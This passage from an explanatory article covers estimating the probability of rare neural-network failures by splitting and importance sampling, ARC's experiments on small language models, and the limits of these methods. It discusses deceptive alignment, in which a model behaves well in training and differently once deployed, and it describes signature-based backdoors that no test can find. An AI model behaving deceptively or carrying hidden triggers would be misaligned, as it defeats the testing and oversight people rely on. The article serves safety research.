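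The first network tested has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that it can violate 172 of its 500 requirements. Splitting found violations of all 172 and returned an estimate of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws missed the eight rarest violations and took about 3 minutes per requirement, compared with about 3 seconds for splitting. Where plain sampling found enough failures for a reliable estimate, the two methods agreed closely.

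Webb and colleagues also tested image classifiers with up to about 2 million parameters. Their estimates again matched plain sampling where the two could be compared, but the estimates for the rarest failures could not be checked this way. CIFAR-10 required longer walks than MNIST, which has about a quarter as many input dimensions.

Another experiment tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1. The probability of failure under random changes of up to 0.2 fell during training. For changes of up to 0.3, it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. A test that only reports whether any failure exists could have missed this difference.

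### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more often from regions where the testers expect failures and then corrects for having done so. Let $g$ be the density of the test distribution and $h$ the density from which the testers actually draw. Each failure counts with weight $g(x)/h(x)$, and the average

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\ge 0]\,\frac{g(x_i)}{h(x_i)}$$

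equals $p$ in expectation, provided that $h$ is positive wherever failures can occur. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the delivery robot crashes when a normally distributed sensor error is at least six standard deviations above its mean, which happens with probability $9.9\times10^{-10}$. If the testers draw errors from the same distribution shifted up by six standard deviations, about half of the draws cause a crash, and a crash at $x$ standard deviations above the original mean has weight $e^{18-6x}$. About 690 draws then estimate the crash probability with a relative standard error of 10%, compared with $10^{11}$ draws under plain sampling.

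#### An efficiency guarantee

The testers in this example knew where the failures were. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, developed a method that uses the model's internal equations to find the failure regions, where the model's output reaches a threshold $\gamma$. It applies to piecewise-linear models, such as ReLU networks, whose inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions.

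The method first finds the most probable failing input. If the input values are independent and equally variable, this is the failing input closest to the mean. The method then draws a flat boundary through that point, at right angles to the line from the mean, and sets aside everything beyond it. It repeats these steps in the remaining space until no failing inputs are left. Finally, it samples from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred at the points it found, which are called dominating points.

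Bai, Huang and colleagues proved that the average squared weight of a draw, divided by $p^2$, grows at most polynomially as $\gamma$ increases. The number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy therefore also grows at most polynomially. Under plain sampling it grows exponentially, because the failure probability falls exponentially. The theorem does not give the number of draws needed for a particular network.

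The guarantee requires finding all the dominating points. To show that none is left, the program has to prove that no failing input exists in the remaining space. This is a formal verification problem, so the method is limited to models small enough for such proofs. In the main experiment, a network with ten inputs and two layers of 20 units had 217 dominating points. With 50,000 draws, the method gave narrow confidence intervals at every noise level tested.

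### A confident estimate that is far too low

Suppose the robot also crashes when the sensor error is at least 5.4 standard deviations below the mean, but the testers don't know this. The true failure probability is then $3.4\times10^{-8}$. With 1,000 draws centred at six, they will almost certainly report about $10^{-9}$ with a standard error of about 8%. Their estimate is 35 times too low, and nothing in the data indicates a problem.

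The estimator is still correct on average, but that average includes draws no tester will ever see. Each draw has a probability of about $2\times10^{-30}$ of landing in the lower failure region, where its weight can be close to $10^{22}$.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. The estimate settles near the probability of the known region, and the usual check on its scatter shows no problem.

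Multilevel splitting can fail in the same way. Suppose a network has a broad failure region with probability $10^{-9}$ and a separate software fault with probability $10^{-6}$. The function $f$ rises towards the broad region from all sides, but it is so low around the fault that the first threshold excludes all the surrounding inputs. A random walk with short steps then can't reach the fault, so splitting finds it only if one of the 10,000 initial draws lands there, which has a probability of about 1%.

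In the other 99% of runs, the estimate is about $10^{-9}$, a thousand times too low. Runs that find the fault give estimates averaging about $10^{-4}$, so the mean over all runs is still right. If the testers repeat the search 30 times to check its accuracy, there is a 74% chance that all 30 runs miss the fault and give about the same wrong answer. Webb and colleagues also used 30 runs for their error bars. Their estimates' agreement with plain sampling is much better evidence than the narrow error bars, but this check is possible only for common failures.

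As in the random-walk versions of pure adaptive search, the underestimate comes from walks that can't cross between separate regions. Arief and colleagues knew of no efficiency proof for splitting that accounts for the quality of the walks.

They propose estimating an upper bound instead. Their method assumes that if an input causes a failure, every more extreme input does too. One safe test then shows that all less extreme inputs are safe, and the method counts every input not shown to be safe as a failure. For the robot, a safe run at high speed would show that lower speeds are also safe when the other readings are the same or less extreme. With few tests, the bound is still valid but may be loose. A fault that occurs only at low speed would violate the assumption.

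### Why AI alignment researchers want such estimates

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance* (2018) that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, since a single failure could cause irreversible damage. Such a system may make ordinary mistakes, but it should never fail catastrophically, even on inputs unlike its training data. This requires a universal bound, but only on the most severe failures.

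ARC proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour even when the behaviour is far too rare to find by sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues that a very rare failure can still occur in deployment, because a model may process many more inputs there than in training. The inputs may also change, either by accident or because an attacker chooses them.

If a change in the input distribution makes every set of inputs at most $C$ times as probable as before, the failure probability $p$ rises to at most $Cp$. With $C=1{,}000$, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ could become $10^{-6}$. This limit does not apply to an attacker who chooses the input.

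ARC is especially concerned about deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training but differently once deployed. Testers could choose a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in deployment, and then estimate how often the model behaves catastrophically. Wu and Hilton note that catastrophe would have to be defined very strictly, so that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident.

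A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text such as words or parts of words. Because these inputs are discrete, arguments from slopes and volumes do not carry over directly. The formula $(1-p)^n$ and the probability calculations behind splitting and importance sampling still apply. Discreteness also helps testers, because a single text can have positive probability, unlike a single point in a continuous space.

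The probabilities are extremely small, though. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a uniformly random sequence of 30 tokens equals any particular sequence with probability $3\times10^{-141}$. A proof that the failure probability is lower than this would show that no sequence fails, but an estimate of zero from sampling would not come close to showing it.

### Experiments with language models

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They drew each token of the input independently from one of eight distributions, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words. The rare event was that the model gave a particular next token the highest score. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could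 run the model only 65,536 times.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling.

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the model's gradient to estimate how much each possible input token raises the target's score. It then draws helpful tokens more often but still chooses every position independently.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses a random walk that changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs with a high target score. It can therefore exploit combinations of tokens.

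The other two methods use what ARC calls activation extrapolation. They fit a probability distribution to the model's internal values (its activations) or its output scores, and extend it to events that don't appear in any sample.

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part of any sample with the second part of any other. With $n$ samples this gives $n^2$ artificial activations, so 65,536 samples would provide about 4.3 billion.
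- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than always giving the same well-chosen answer. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The ranking also varied between distributions.

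The scoring rule penalized underestimates more than overestimates. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, the penalty is $p/q-\ln(p/q)-1$. An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. The methods often returned zero, which would have an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Testers who need these estimates in practice would not have those known probabilities.

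#### Splitting inside the model

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested multilevel splitting on activations, using the same models and input distributions. Activations are continuous, so a random walk can move through them in small steps. The walk follows a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs. The objective is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token.

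The scoring rule stays finite for an estimate of zero. When it penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more, QLD did better than splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero because they found no input that produced a rare target.

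Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not safety certificates. The fitted distribution may be wrong in its tails, and the walk may reach some activations that don't correspond to any real text. The measured probabilities are also uncertain. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a standard error of almost 50%.

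Both studies are limited to small models, independent input tokens and single-token outputs. ARC acknowledges that a developer could simply block a dangerous token. The failures that worry ARC involve long texts or sequences of actions, and these experiments don't show that any of the methods would work for such failures.

### Triggers that no feasible test would reveal

Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains one particular pattern of 128 bits. A random pattern matches with probability $3\times10^{-39}$, so finding it at a billion tests per second would take about $10^{22}$ years on average. If nothing in the output changes until all 128 bits match, $f$ is flat everywhere else. Splitting then has no intermediate thresholds to use, and importance sampling has no information about where to concentrate samples.

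*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious developer can use a digital signature scheme to hide a backdoor in any model. A digital signature is a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature of another part and, if so, gives the output the attacker wants. A tester who could find a triggering input without the key could also forge signatures, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible.

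This is the strongest objection to any guarantee from testing, and it applies to every search that uses only inputs and outputs, however cleverly it chooses the inputs. It does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers, because someone has to build them in. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes these constructions from backdoors that an attacker plants by manipulating the training data.

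Access to a model's internals can help estimate the probability of such failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but someone who sees that the model computes SHA-256 can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation in ARC's experiments, but ARC remains interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't have to find a failing input, as importance sampling does.

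ARC also hopes to use such estimates to train models to have a lower estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this would amount to adversarial training, but activation extrapolation could reduce failures even when nobody can find an input that triggers them. QLD is only an early step towards this, and training against an inaccurate estimate might lower the estimate without making failures less likely.

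#### Relaxed adversarial training

Evan Hubinger developed another response in *Relaxed Adversarial Training for Inner Alignment* (2019), building on a proposal by Christiano. The adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, rather than produce a complete input on which the model fails, as in ordinary adversarial training. An overseer who can inspect the model's internals then judges how likely such inputs are and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on them.

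A common example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The adversary can't supply the factors, but it can describe an input that contains them. Training can then penalise the model's response to the factors without anyone factoring the number, but only if the overseer can see how the model would respond if it recognised them.

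Latent adversarial training replaces the search for an input text with a continuous search over the model's activations. The adversary looks for a small change to the activations that causes bad behaviour. If one internal unit records whether a signature is valid, for example, the adversary can switch it on without a valid signature. This search can use gradients, but real inputs may never produce the changed activations, so the model may have to unlearn harmless behaviour. A search limited to small changes can also miss a trigger that changes the activations by a large amount.

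Access to a model's internals is not always enough either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor in certain models built on random features so that even someone with the full model and its training data can't detect it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this rules out a general method for detecting every backdoor from a model's weights. The result covers only specific training methods, so inspection could still work on other kinds of model.

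*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for some tasks, a user can disarm a backdoor without detecting it. In the simplest case, the correct answer $F$ satisfies $F(x+r)=F(x)+F(r)$, where values wrap around at the end of their range, like hours on a clock. The user draws $r$ uniformly at random, asks the model about $x+r$ and about $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question is uniformly random on its own, even if an attacker has put a trigger in $x$. If the model is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the result is therefore wrong with probability at most $2p$ for every $x$, including the worst one. Random testing can establish that $p$ is small, so combined with this method it protects against inputs chosen by an attacker. The method does not extend to recognising images or writing text, which do not follow such a rule.
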